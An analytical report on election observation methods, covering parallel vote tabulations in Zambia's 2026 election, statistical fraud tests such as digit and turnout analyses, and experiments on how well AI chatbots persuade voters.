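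The margin depends on the number of stations, not the number of ballots. Neighbours often vote alike, so 400 ballots from one village provide much less information about the country than 400 ballots from all over it. At 400 votes per station, the sample would contain 400,000 ballots, and treating each one as a separate random choice would give a margin of only 0.15 points, which is far too small.

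A PVT may not be able to identify the winner of a close election. In a two-candidate race, each point one candidate gains is a point the other loses, so the margin of error on the lead is twice that on either candidate's share, or about 2.5 points here. A PVT of this size could not identify the winner of a race that ended 50.5% to 49.5%. Quadrupling the sample to 4,000 stations would only halve the margin of error.

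### Zambia, August 2026

Zambia's presidential election of 13 August 2026 is a recent case in which a PVT contradicted the official figures. The Christian Churches Monitoring Group, a nonpartisan coalition of faith-based organisations, placed observers at 1,500 of the country's 13,529 polling stations, with some in every constituency. CCMG (2026) received results from 1,491 of them and compared its estimates with the official result:

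| | PVT estimate | PVT range | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 53.5% | 52.9–54.1% | 57.2% |
| Hakainde Hichilema, the president | 56.0% | 54.3–57.7% | 60.5% |
| Brian Mundubile, the main challenger | 42.3% | 40.7–44.0% | 37.9% |

All three official figures are outside the range. CCMG attributed the gap to 30 constituencies where official turnout was at least 10 points above the highest plausible figure. In one of them, Lusangazi Central, Mundubile led by about 64% to 33% in the estimates, but Hichilema led by 51% to 46% in the official result.

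CCMG could also check some individual stations, because it had obtained the tally centres' records for four constituencies, which covered 24 stations in its sample. At 13 of them, the tally centre's figures matched the ones officials had announced at the station. At one, Mundubile's party had gained 10 votes. At the other ten, Hichilema's party had gained an average of 178. At Nameto Basic School, for example, the party's total rose from 645 to 808 while every other figure stayed the same. Careless copying would probably have helped both parties about equally, so these ten changes are strong evidence that somebody added votes after the count.

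Mongu Central is harder to explain because its official turnout was 29 points above the PVT range, yet all nine sampled stations there matched the tally centre's records. Somebody may have added votes only at stations without a CCMG observer. Groups can keep their sample secret before election day, but by the time officials add up the results, everyone at a station has seen whether an observer was there. Avoiding the sampled stations would not hide a large fraud, though, because the inflated national total would still differ from the PVT estimate.

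The PVT supported the official result on who had won. The turnout gap of 3.7 points amounts to roughly 330,000 ballots. According to allAfrica's *President Hichilema Re-Elected Amid Tensions* (2026), the official count was 2,965,326 votes to 1,856,217, a lead of about 1.1 million. Even if every extra ballot had gone to Hichilema, he would still have won by about 780,000 votes without them. CCMG reached the same conclusion about the winner but warned that the added votes could affect each party's share of the proportional representation seats.

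There are good reasons to trust the estimate. In the 2016 election, CCMG (2016) put Hichilema at 47.8%, plus or minus 2.5 points, and the official figure was 47.6%, so the group does not dispute every count. In 2026, only nine stations went unreported, and even if they had differed from the rest as much as possible, they could have moved the estimate by only about 0.6 points. Missing stations are still a concern, because observers may lose access where fraud is most likely. In Kalomo Central, activists from Hichilema's party chased CCMG's observers away from two counts.

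Foreign observers also saw the process get worse. The EU's election observation mission had observers at 64 of the 226 tally centres (EU EOM, 2026). On 14 August, the election commission suspended counting for six hours, citing violence. In all of the mission's observations before the suspension, staff made sure that the figures in the digital system matched the tally sheet; afterwards, they did so in 81%. The commission also refused to publish results by polling station. Most statistical fraud tests need these results, and anyone could have used them to repeat CCMG's comparison across the country.

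A convincing PVT does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. allAfrica's *How Zambia Defeated an Election Petition Without Ever Arguing the Case* (2026) reports that the government closed the main courts on 24 August, the day before the deadline for challenging the result. Linda Kasonde, a human rights lawyer, emailed a petition to the chief justice, who said he would forward it, but another court official announced that no petition had arrived in time. The president's inauguration went ahead without a hearing.

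### Collecting every tally sheet

A party or observer group can also try to collect the results from every polling station, which removes the sampling error. Venezuela's opposition did this after the July 2024 presidential election. Its volunteers gathered the tally sheets that voting machines printed at each station, and the opposition published more than 80% of them online. The sheets gave its candidate, Edmundo González, about 67% of the vote and President Nicolás Maduro about 30%. The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner without publishing results by station. Calabrese and Müller write in *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy around the World* that the opposition showed that its candidate had enough votes to win by a large margin.

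The missing sheets were not a random sample, but they could hardly have changed the winner. If the stations were of similar size, González's 67% of the vote at 80% of them is about 54% of the national vote, enough to win without any votes at the others.

The two methods require different kinds of trust. A party has an interest in the result, so its collection is convincing only if outsiders can check that the sheets are genuine. A nonpartisan PVT group has less reason to cheat, but outsiders have to trust that it drew its sample fairly and reported every station. Full collection also needs far more people. CCMG's *Statement on the conduct of voting counting and results verification* (2026) reports that 111 CCMG observers covered every polling station in the Chawama by-election in January 2026. Covering the whole country in August would have taken 13,529.

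### Why a PVT cannot detect persuasion

A parallel vote tabulation (PVT) tests whether officials reported the votes that people cast. A voter who changes sides after watching a deepfake still casts a genuine ballot. Officials count it and observers record the result, so the vote is included in both the official total and the observers' estimate. The two can therefore match perfectly no matter how much voters were manipulated before the vote.

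If a network of AI-run accounts persuades 3% of voters to switch to the opponent, a candidate who would have won by 52% to 48% loses by 49% to 51%. If the count is honest, a large enough PVT will confirm the 49%. Observers will then correctly report that the official result reflects the ballots, even though the operation changed the winner.

A parallel vote tabulation also cannot show why people stayed at home. CCMG's estimate confirmed that turnout in Zambia had fallen from 70.6% in 2021 to about 53.5%, but the results from polling stations would look the same whether voters were afraid, had lost interest, or believed something false about the election.

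A group that publishes a successful PVT can therefore defend the claim that the official results reflect the ballots cast. It should be careful about saying that the results reflect the will of the people, because that also requires that voters formed their opinions freely, which the group did not test.

### Fabricated results and false claims of fraud

Observers can use a PVT to counter influence operations that lie about the result. If a fake results table shows the challenger winning with 58% and the PVT range is 41% to 44%, the table is wrong, regardless of who made it or what software they used. The estimate is equally useful against a false claim that officials stole the election.

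On 14 August, while Zambia's official count was still under way, Mundubile claimed victory based on his party's own "Parallel Voter Tabulation" (allAfrica, *Zambia Opposition Leader Claims Election Victory Amid Reports of Violence*, 2026). CCMG's estimate of 42.3% contradicts that claim. The party said its figures came from polling stations and totalling centres nationwide, but that does not establish that the stations were a random sample. A party that relies on the first results its agents send in could easily mistake a lead in its strongholds for a national victory.

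CCMG could have refuted Mundubile's claim that day. In a preliminary statement on 14 August, CCMG (2026) said it had completed its PVT but would release the estimates only after the official results. The commission declared the result on 18 August, and CCMG published its estimates on 20 August, a week after the vote. Groups have good reason to wait, since only the commission can declare a winner and an early estimate could look like an attempt to do so. But a false claim can spread unchallenged while they wait. A group can use a PVT to refute a claim within hours only if it decides in advance to publish that quickly.

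Nigeria will hold its next general election on 16 January 2027. *AI-Generated Fake Results, Deepfakes Could Fuel 2027 Election Misinformation* (allAfrica, 2026), a Premium Times report, quotes the newspaper's publisher, Dapo Olorunyomi, on the increasing use of AI "to produce fabricated election results". *INEC urges media to amplify truth as AI misinformation mounts* (Suleiman, 2026) reports that the election commission's chairman, Joash Amupitan, has also warned that AI tools can generate synthetic documents in seconds. Neither warning includes a documented case of an AI-made result sheet, but the risk is plausible because AI tools are now good at producing images full of text. Distrust of the commission would also make a forgery easier to believe. *Nigeria's Election Body Faces Trust Gap* (Diarra, 2026) reports that the opposition's vice-presidential candidate, Usman Bugaje, is already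 demanding that the commission open its work to scrutiny.

A PVT would be much better at refuting a fake national total than a fake sheet from one polling station. Nigeria had 176,846 polling units in 2023, so a sample of 1,500 would include fewer than one in a hundred. If a forged sheet is purportedly from a unit outside the sample, the PVT group has no copy to compare it with. To refute it, someone would need the official sheet, a photograph of the notice at the station or a party agent's copy.

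Nigerian officials are supposed to scan and upload each result sheet, which would provide that comparison. The citizen observer group Yiaga Africa tested the process in the commission's mock election in November 2026, using its PVT method and a results dashboard. It planned to send 347 observers and 60 data clerks (Eboesomi, 2026, *Yiaga deploys 347 observers, 60 data clerks for INEC's mock election exercise*). Afterwards, Yiaga reported that some devices had failed to scan and upload sheets despite repeated attempts (Eboesomi, 2026, *Yiaga flags BVAS malfunctions, 47-ward gap in INEC's mock election exercise*). If that happens on election day, a forger could choose a station whose genuine sheet is missing.

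Forgers can also imitate the observers. *When the Fakes Borrow the Trust*, an opinion piece by Sikananu, a media trainer, reports that after polls closed in Zambia, posts with forged UN emblems claimed that international observers had congratulated a candidate before any results existed. It also describes a fake front page of Zimbabwe's Herald newspaper. The piece argues that simple imitations of trusted institutions were more effective in Zambia than elaborate deepfakes, but offers no measurements to support this. Still, a fake PVT estimate would be easy to make, because a real one is only a few numbers under a logo.

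CCMG had announced that it would publish nothing before the official result, so anyone could have recognised a "CCMG estimate" from 15 August as a fake. Other groups can gain the same advantage by announcing the time and web address of their statement before election day. Journalists also need a phone number they can call to check a suspicious document.

### Random samples of voters' feeds

Observers could use the same statistical idea to study the online campaign. Instead of choosing which accounts to follow, a group would choose voters at random and ask permission to record the public posts that appear in their feeds. If a piece of content reaches a share p of the electorate, the chance that nobody in a panel of n voters sees it is

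(1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 voters and content that reached 0.5% of the electorate, this is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

| Share of electorate reached | Average number of panel members who see it | Chance that the panel misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

The panel would make negative findings far more useful. If nobody on it saw a particular fake, the group could say with 95% confidence that the fake had reached less than about 0.3% of voters. A mission that follows prominent accounts cannot set such a limit. But estimates of reach would be rough. If five members saw the fake, it could have reached anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2% of voters.

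A panel could also find the network of 5,000 invented citizens that a mission's account list would miss. The network gets a million views a day, and if they all come from an electorate of 10 million, a 1,000-member panel will account for about 100 of them. But each of the network's posts has only 50 views, so hardly any two members will see the same one. Analysts would have to notice that, of the perhaps several hundred thousand posts the panel sees each day, dozens make the same claim in different words. The 0.7% is the chance that the panel fails to record the content, and doesn't include the chance that analysts overlook it afterwards.

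Refusal is a more serious problem. CCMG got results from 99.4% of its sampled stations, but many voters would refuse to let strangers record their phones, and those who agree may see different content from those who refuse. Suppose a fake reaches 5% of the most distrustful tenth of voters and nobody else, so its overall reach is 0.5%. A random panel would include about 100 voters from that tenth. If most of them refuse and only 20 join, the chance of missing the fake rises from 0.7% to about 36%. The group can give more weight to the distrustful voters who join, but weighting cannot reveal a fake that none of them saw.

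The panel would also be expensive. Paying 1,000 people $10 a week for eight weeks would cost $80,000, not counting staff to recruit them and read the posts. Funding for citizen observation is already shrinking. A smaller panel would be cheaper but much less sensitive. With 200 members, it would have about a 37% chance of missing content that reached 0.5% of voters.

A recorded feed raises the same privacy problems as a donated conversation, so the software should discard private messages and friends-only posts before anything leaves the phone. As a result, the panel cannot see what spreads through private apps. This would be a major gap in Zambia. Sikananu describes WhatsApp as one of the main channels there, where a false claim comes from a cousin, a workmate or a church group.

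The US news organisation The Markup has tried something close to this. For its Citizen Browser project in 2020 and 2021, it paid a national panel of Facebook users to install software that recorded what Facebook showed them. The software ran on desktop computers, so it did not record what people saw on their phones.

Surveys are cheaper but provide weaker evidence. Calabrese and Müller report that in a survey of TikTok users taken after the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, 73% of respondents recalled seeing a large amount of content about Călin Georgescu. Like an exit poll, the survey is weak because it relies on what people remember, and Georgescu's fame after winning the round may have affected their memories.

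A group that already runs PVTs has some of what it would need for a panel. CCMG had 330 long-term observers, at least one in every constituency, and if each had recruited three voters, the panel would have had 990 members. To choose those voters at random, CCMG would have needed a list of voters, but it says it never received a copy of Zambia's voter register. Its observers could have picked households at random instead, but with 79 recorded incidents of violence during the campaign, many people might not have wanted a stranger to come to their home and ask to record their phone.

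## Statistical checks on vote and turnout figures

Election forensics uses statistical tests to look for signs of fraud in published vote and turnout figures. Unlike a PVT, it doesn't need observers at polling stations, so an analyst abroad can test an election that no mission attended. But it needs results for small areas, ideally for each polling station, and some authorities refuse to publish them, as Zambia's did in August 2026.

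Analysts designed the main statistical tests to catch officials who invent totals, add ballots or adjust percentages. An influence operation that persuades voters involves none of these, so the tests are a poor way to find one. Observers still need to understand the tests, because losing candidates and activists often cite them as proof of a stolen election.

### Digit tests

Benford's law describes a pattern in many collections of numbers, such as the populations of cities, in which low leading digits are more common than high ones. The first digit is little use in elections. If two evenly matched candidates split about 1,000 votes at each polling station, nearly all their totals will begin with 4 or 5. Analysts therefore use the second digit. Under the law, the probability that it is d is

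P(d) = Σ log₁₀(1 + 1/(10k + d)), summed over k = 1 to 9

Under Benford's law, the second digit is 0 in 12.0% of numbers, and the share falls steadily to 8.5% for 9, giving an average second digit of 4.187. Supporters of the test treat a significant difference between this figure and the average second digit of a candidate's totals as a sign of fraud.

Nobody has established why honest vote totals should follow this law. In *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011) tried the test on simulated two-candidate elections with 1,000 districts each. When the districts varied in size, 57 of 170 averages from honest elections differed significantly from the predicted 4.187, a false alarm rate of 34%. The researchers then moved an average of 15% of the loser's votes to the winner, and the test missed the fraud in 102 of 170 averages, or 60%. When all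 the districts were the same size, the test flagged 80 of 102 averages from honest elections, compared with 72 from fraudulent ones. Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook compared the test's success rate to "a toss of a coin".

Ukraine's 2004 presidential election allows a comparison using real votes. By one estimate, officials falsified between 5% and 10% of the vote in the November runoff to help Viktor Yanukovych. The Supreme Court annulled the runoff, and the same two candidates met again in December under much closer observation. The second digits of Yanukovych's county totals averaged 4.37 in November and 4.28 in December. With 755 counties, chance alone typically moves such an average by about 0.1, so neither figure is clearly abnormal and the difference between them means little.

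Walter Mebane, a University of Michigan political scientist and a leading advocate of second-digit tests, objected that the simulations had no apparent relevance to any actual election. But in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"* (2011), he also conceded that the usefulness of the tests "remains an open question". Given that uncertainty, observers should not base accusations on these tests.

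Tests of the last digit have a better theoretical basis. In a total such as 274, the 4 is close to random, so each digit should appear at the end of about 10% of totals. This expectation fails if many totals are very small or all fall within a narrow range. *What the Numbers Say* (Beber and Scacco 2012) draws on laboratory experiments in which people who made up numbers favoured some digits and repeated digits too rarely, so invented totals should contain too few endings such as 33 or 77. Beber and Scacco found substantial evidence of manipulation in Nigeria's 2003 and Senegal's 2007 presidential elections, which observers had also doubted.

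The last-digit test finds only totals that somebody made up. If an official adds 150 votes to a genuine total of 274, the last digit of the new total is as random as before. An official who lets a computer choose the false totals can also avoid the human habits the test depends on.

### Turnout and the winner's share

Ballot stuffing raises turnout and the winner's share of the vote at the same polling stations. Analysts look for this by plotting each station's turnout against the winner's share. In many honest elections, the stations form a single rounded cloud. Stuffing moves some of them towards the corner where turnout and the winner's share are both 100%.

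Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, turned this into a model with two kinds of fraud. In "incremental" fraud, officials add some ballots for the winner and switch some of the opponents' votes. The winner then receives

N × [av + x(1 − a) + x^α(1 − v)a]

where N is the number of registered voters, a is the honest turnout, v is the winner's honest share, x is the fraction of non-voters for whom officials add a ballot, and α controls how many opposition votes they switch. In "extreme" fraud, x is close to 1, so the winner gets nearly every possible vote.

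For example, at a station with 1,000 registered voters, 60% turnout and an evenly split vote, officials would add 80 ballots and switch 12 if x is 0.2 and α is 2.

| | Honest count | After fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the winner | 300 | 392 |
| Votes for others | 300 | 288 |
| Turnout | 60% | 68% |
| Winner's share | 50% | 57.6% |

To estimate how common the fraud was, Klimek and colleagues simulated elections with different rates of each kind and chose the rates that best matched the real results. For Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, the best match had incremental fraud in 64% of areas and extreme fraud in 3.3%. For Uganda, the figures were 49% and 1.1%. The rates for the other countries, including Austria, Spain and Switzerland, were at or near zero.

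About 3,000 Russian areas reported turnout near 100% with every vote for the governing party, which is hard to explain innocently. A moderate rise in both turnout and support is weaker evidence of fraud, because a party that gets its supporters to the polls produces the same pattern. Klimek and colleagues saw signs of this in Finland, where the True Finns party had mobilised voters in most of the country but the winning party did much better around Helsinki.

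Regional differences in party support can also distort the cloud. In Canada, the winning Conservatives took 16.5% of the vote in Quebec but more than 40% in most other provinces, so the chart has two clusters. The model found no fraud there, but an analyst who expected a single cloud could have wrongly suspected it.

### Too many round percentages

Officials under orders to deliver a good result may aim for a round figure, such as 80% turnout. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, counted the Russian polling stations where turnout or the leader's share was within 0.05 points of a whole number. By chance, each figure has about a one in ten probability of falling that close, so the share of stations with at least one such figure should be about

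1 − 0.9² = 0.19

With 90,000 stations, the expected number is 17,100, and chance would typically move it by only about 120. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations to account for the stations' actual sizes. The elections of 2000 and 2003 looked normal, but every federal election they examined from 2004 to 2012 had roughly 1,000 to 2,000 more such stations than expected.

Positive results on this test have fewer innocent explanations than those on the others. Tired officials might round a count of 498 ballots to 500, but Russian polling stations record ballot counts, not percentages. To reach exactly 80% turnout at a station with 1,135 voters, an official has to report 908 ballots, which is not a round number. The excess was also concentrated in certain regions. However, the test shows only that officials adjusted some figures, and it would miss a false turnout figure such as 79.61%.

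### False alarms in South Korea and Pennsylvania

Mebane later developed a model called "eforensics", which also looks for combinations of high turnout and strong support for the winner. After South Korea's 2020 election, he estimated in a working paper that a significant share of the winning party's votes might be "fraudulent". The country's Supreme Court investigated and found no evidence of misconduct, according to *How an American professor's contested work was used to fuel election doubts* (Walker, 2026). Mebane had warned that the "frauds" in his model might not involve wrongdoing, but politicians and online commentators cited the paper as evidence of a stolen election.

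In 2025 Mebane applied the model to Pennsylvania's 2024 presidential vote, and the estimated number of potentially fraudulent votes exceeded Donald Trump's winning margin. Walker and Huseman (2026), in *His model was built to detect voter fraud*, report that three political scientists then ran the model on simulated elections with no fraud, and it estimated about as much fraud as it had in Pennsylvania. Mebane replied that the simulation might have reproduced heavy mobilisation or strategic voting, which the model can also flag. That may be true, but this ambiguity is a reason not to call the result fraud. Seven pages into his paper, Mebane acknowledged that "most or almost all" of one category of suspect votes might be false positives.

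An activist group, the Election Truth Alliance, promoted the findings, cited them in a lawsuit and displayed a donation link in a video about them. Kirill Kalinin, a former student of Mebane's, told Walker and Huseman that such methods work well on autocracies but that he was less sure about democracies. This fits the evidence from Russia, where several different tests found enormous anomalies.

A false alarm about fraud can have some of the same effects as an influence operation. Walker describes an experiment in which South Korean voters read a hypothetical claim by a prominent foreign academic that fraud was very likely. They became more inclined to believe that fraud had occurred and less confident in the election. Someone who wants to discredit an honest result could therefore use a respected academic's chart instead of forging evidence. Missions should be careful about publishing such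 charts.

### Georgia's disputed election of 2024

Georgia's governing party, Georgian Dream, officially won 53.92% of the vote on 26 October 2024. Opposition parties rejected the result. Analysts reported a "Russian tail", a cluster of polling stations with unusually strong support for the governing party that resembled the pattern in Russian elections.

Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Dream statistics* (2024) applied a method popularised by the physicist Sergey Shpilkin. The analyst compares the leader's votes with everyone else's at each level of turnout and assumes that the ratio should stay the same. Suppose the leader gets as many votes as the opposition at most stations, but 1,500 votes to the opposition's 1,000 at some others. The analyst would count 500 of those 1,500 votes as anomalous. But all 500 could be genuine if those stations are in villages that have always supported the leader.

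The analyst Ivan Shukshin calculated that Georgian Dream would have had 49.25% without the anomalous votes, which implies removing about 9% of all votes, or roughly 190,000. *Statistical and Mathematical Evidence of Rigged Parliamentary Elections in Georgia, 2024* (2024) gives a range of 140,000 to 200,000 manipulated votes by one method and 90,000 to 245,000 by another. The agreement among the three estimates adds limited support because they all come from the same official figures. If those figures reflect a real difference between town and country, several methods can mistake that difference for manipulation.

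The other details do not fit ordinary ballot stuffing. Novaya Gazeta Europe found no excess of round percentages, and the anomalies were mainly at rural stations with low turnout, whereas stuffing raises turnout. About 89% of stations had machines to process ballots, and officials then recounted those ballots by hand. Roman Udot, an analyst who also observed the election, saw no irregularities in the counting but alleged that party loyalists had paid people and taken their identity documents to keep them from voting. Either this or apathy among opposition supporters could lower turnout while raising the governing party's share.

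The best evidence for manipulation came from comparing the figures with citizen observers' reports. About 72% of voters at the anomalous stations were in regions where observers had reported mass violations. But many regions with reported violations had no significant anomalies. Novaya Gazeta Europe concluded that there had probably been fraud, but that Georgian Dream would probably still have been the largest party without it.

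DFWatch's *Tbilisi's truth machine* (2026), an opinion piece, accepts that voters faced real pressure but argues that this does not prove anyone fabricated the result. It notes that ODIHR's observers found vote secrecy potentially compromised in 24% of their observations, yet assessed the adding up of results positively. Both findings can be true, because officials can honestly count a vote that someone cast for the governing party only because a party worker was watching. A statistical test might detect the effect of such pressure if it was concentrated in certain places, but could not distinguish it from the effect of enthusiasm.

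Georgian Dream's vote share rose from 54% in 2024 to 82% in the next year's local elections, while turnout fell from 60% to 41% (Europe Elects, 2025). Multiplying share by turnout gives about 32% of registered voters in 2024 and 34% in 2025, so the party's support barely changed in absolute terms, and most of the rise in its share could have come from opposition voters staying at home. The 82% is therefore misleading on its own, and the evidence for fraud has to come from the results of individual precincts, where Europe Elects found serious signs of falsification. The comparison with the 2021 local elections is more suspicious, since only about 24% of registered voters chose the party then.

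### What a gap between polls and results proves

Much of the argument over Georgia's 2024 election concerned exit polls. DFWatch reports that Edison Research, polling for an opposition-leaning television channel, put Georgian Dream at 41%, about 13 points below the official result. Another pollster, HarrisX, reported unexplained discrepancies of at least 172,523 votes in 27 districts.

In principle, polls could help to separate persuasion from a false count. Suppose that a candidate has 52% support a week before the vote and polls are perfectly accurate:

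| What happens | Poll a week before | Exit poll | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| An operation persuades 3% of all voters to leave the candidate | 52% | 49% | 49% |
| Officials take away 3 points | 52% | 52% | 49% |

A gap between an early poll and the result proves very little about influence. Polls are commonly off by three points, and a genuine late change in opinion may come from a debate or a scandal instead of a covert operation.

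A 13-point gap is too large for sampling error in a well-run national exit poll, but it could still arise if Georgian Dream voters were less willing to be interviewed. If 54% of voters really chose Georgian Dream, and 45% of them agreed to be interviewed compared with 76% of other voters, the poll would show 41%. A difference in response rates that large is possible when people distrust a pollster working for the other side's television channel. But this may not be the best explanation, because voters who fear the government have a reason to exaggerate their support for it. The gap was a good reason to investigate, but could not by itself establish whether the pollster or the election commission was wrong.

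### Why persuasion leaves ordinary figures

Like a PVT, these tests miss persuasion because persuaded voters cast genuine ballots. If 3% of voters across a country change sides, a candidate's total at one polling station might fall from 412 to 397. The last digit is still random, and the candidate's percentage is no more likely to be a whole number. On the chart of turnout and support, the whole cloud moves down three percentage points but keeps its shape. Analysts look for an unusual shape, so they have no reason to suspect that the cloud would otherwise have been higher.

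An operation that mobilises voters could mislead analysts further. If a network of fake accounts frightened one party's supporters into voting, mainly in areas where the party was already strong, turnout and support would rise together, as they do when officials stuff ballot boxes. The test might flag those areas, and an analyst could wrongly accuse local election officials of fraud.

### Comparing swings between districts

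An operation may reach some areas much more than others, for example because it uses a regional language or buys local advertisements. Analysts could then compare the swing (the change in a party's vote share since the last election) in exposed and unexposed districts. Such comparisons can reveal changes that other tests miss. For example, *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* (2023) reported extreme swings in some areas, although a test for ballot stuffing found no significant effect.

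Suppose a country has 400 districts, half of them exposed to an operation, and that swings have a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' average swings is

√(4²/200 + 4²/200) = 0.4 points

If the exposed districts swung one point further against a candidate, the difference would be 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large only about 1% of the time. A difference of 0.3 points, which could decide a close election, is only 0.75 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about 45% of the time. For a 0.3-point difference to reach 2.5 standard errors, the analyst would need about 4,400 districts.

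In practice, the standard error would usually be larger, because neighbouring districts tend to swing together. If 400 districts provided only as much information as 100 independent ones, the standard error would double to 0.8 points, and a one-point difference would no longer be statistically significant.

An operation also rarely reaches everyone in some districts and no one in others. If 60% of voters in one group of districts and 40% in the other saw the material, and it changed the votes of 1% of those who saw it, the share of voters who switched would differ by only 0.2 percentage points between the groups. If the material reached every district equally, there would be no difference, however many votes it changed.

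Even a clear one-point difference does not prove that the operation caused it, because exposed areas are likely to differ in other ways. Suppose that urban districts swung four points further than rural ones because of rising rents, and that 60% of the exposed districts were urban compared with 35% of the others. The exposed group would swing one point further (0.25 × 4) even if the operation had no effect. An operator might also choose districts where opinion was already moving.

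Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing similar districts and checking whether the exposed and unexposed groups moved together in earlier elections. They should also decide which districts count as exposed before looking at the results, or they may be tempted to choose the ones with the largest swings. But they first need to know where the material went, and platforms seldom publish that. A panel of 1,000 voters who shared their feeds would average only 2.5 members in each of the 400 districts.

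### False voting information and turnout

Suppression is easier to look for than persuasion when somebody sends false voting information to a particular area. If a message gives people in one town the wrong polling station, some may not vote, and turnout there should fall compared with similar towns. The ballots cast are still genuine, so digit tests would find nothing.

In Canada's 2011 federal election, automated phone calls (robocalls) told some voters that their polling stations had moved. Cornwall and Kessler (2012), in *Does Misinformation Demobilize the Electorate?*, studied 27 electoral districts where the media had reported misleading or harassing calls. Turnout was 53.3% in those districts and 52.1% elsewhere, but this does not show that the calls were harmless, because the affected districts also had closer races, which usually attract more voters. The average winning margin was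 16.3 points in those districts and 22.8 points elsewhere.

Cornwall and Kessler therefore compared polling stations within each district. The callers had apparently targeted opposition supporters, so turnout should have fallen most at stations where the opposition had been strong in 2008. Turnout fell at such stations across the country, but it fell more in the districts with reported calls. They estimated that the calls lowered turnout in those districts by about three percentage points, or roughly 2,500 voters per district, with a lower bound of about 1,000.

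This is a much better design than comparing whole districts, but the result depends on which districts count as affected. The list grew from 27 districts to 77 as the scandal spread, and the estimated effect was much smaller and statistically insignificant with later lists. Cornwall and Kessler thought the early list was more reliable because it apparently came from inside the official investigation. They also warned that their findings could not prove misconduct or cast doubt on the result in any particular district.

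A court had to settle that with other evidence. In 2013 Canada's Federal Court found fraud in six districts but let the results stand, ruling that the calls had not changed the outcome, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Robocalls Raise Concern Over Charter Right to Vote* (2013).

Hoax bomb threats in the US state of Georgia on election day in 2024 are a more recent test case for disruption in known places. NPR's *Bomb threats were called in to polling places in multiple states* (2024) reports that officials tied the threats to Russia. Police searched polling places in DeKalb and Fulton counties, and officials kept the affected ones open late to compensate.

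*Does Extending Polling Hours Compensate for Bomb Threats?* (2025) compares each location's ratio of election-day votes to early and postal votes in 2024 with its ratio in 2020. It then applies a permutation test. In Fulton, for example, five of 177 polling places had closed, so a computer repeatedly picked five at random and recorded how far their ratios differed from the rest. If the difference for the five that closed is more extreme than for nearly all the random sets, chance is a poor explanation.

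Election-day voting was detectably lower at the closed locations in DeKalb but not in Fulton. The comparison may have missed an effect in Fulton, because another 27 precincts there had received threats without closing. The researchers could not identify these precincts, so some of the places counted as unthreatened had been threatened. Across both counties, 9,966 registered voters at the closed locations did not vote. Trump won the state by about 115,100 votes, so these closures could not have changed the winner.

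Observers who want to use this method need a record of where false information went. When a voter reports a fake message about voting, observers should note the voter's polling station, the time and any sign that the sender targeted particular areas. They should collect the same details from places with few complaints, because a list compiled after a scandal breaks may mostly show where people read the news rather than where the messages went. A fake announcement that reaches the whole country, such as the video that falsely showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential race, leaves no unexposed area for comparison.

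## Showing that an operation changed an election

When comparisons between districts fail, anyone who says that an operation "changed the election" needs other evidence that voters saw the material, that some of them voted differently because of it, and that enough did so to alter the result.

### What each claim requires

Reach is the easiest to show. A platform can count how many different people saw a post, and outsiders can make a rough estimate from a panel of voters who share their feeds. Public view counts are weaker evidence because they include repeat views and foreign viewers.

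The best evidence that voters changed their minds comes from an experiment that randomly assigns who sees the material. Simply comparing people who saw a video with people who didn't can be misleading, because a candidate's supporters are more likely to see videos that praise the candidate.

To show that an operation changed the result, researchers have to compare the net number of votes it changed with the winning margin, after subtracting any voters it drove away. Suppose a candidate wins by 510,000 votes to 490,000. An operation on the winner's side changed the result if it won over more than 10,000 people who would have voted for the loser, or if it kept more than 20,000 of the loser's supporters at home. An estimate of 12,000 converts, plus or minus 5,000, would not settle whether the result changed.

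### Persuasion experiments in 2025 and 2026

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far on political persuasion by chatbots. The researchers paid 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, people who talked to a persuasive chatbot ended up 9.4 points closer to its position than a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points.

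These were opinions on issues, which are easier to shift than a choice between well-known candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could change support for candidates. Before the 2024 US election, the chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in three rounds of messages. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. It puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

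Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day, because a move of 2 points on a preference scale does not mean that 2% of people changed their vote. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among participants who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot.

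The effects were larger in Canada, where 1,530 people completed a similar experiment before the 2025 federal election. The share choosing Mark Carney's Liberals rose by 5.0 points after a conversation with a pro-Carney chatbot. A chatbot supporting Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, raised his party's share by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence.

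In the same experiment, participants who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot were 8.4 points more likely to choose Carney than those who talked to the pro-Poilievre chatbot. That gap combines the effects of one chatbot moving participants towards Carney and the other moving them away from him, so it overstates what a one-sided operation could achieve. The same applies to the gaps in Poland, which were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki among 2,118 participants.

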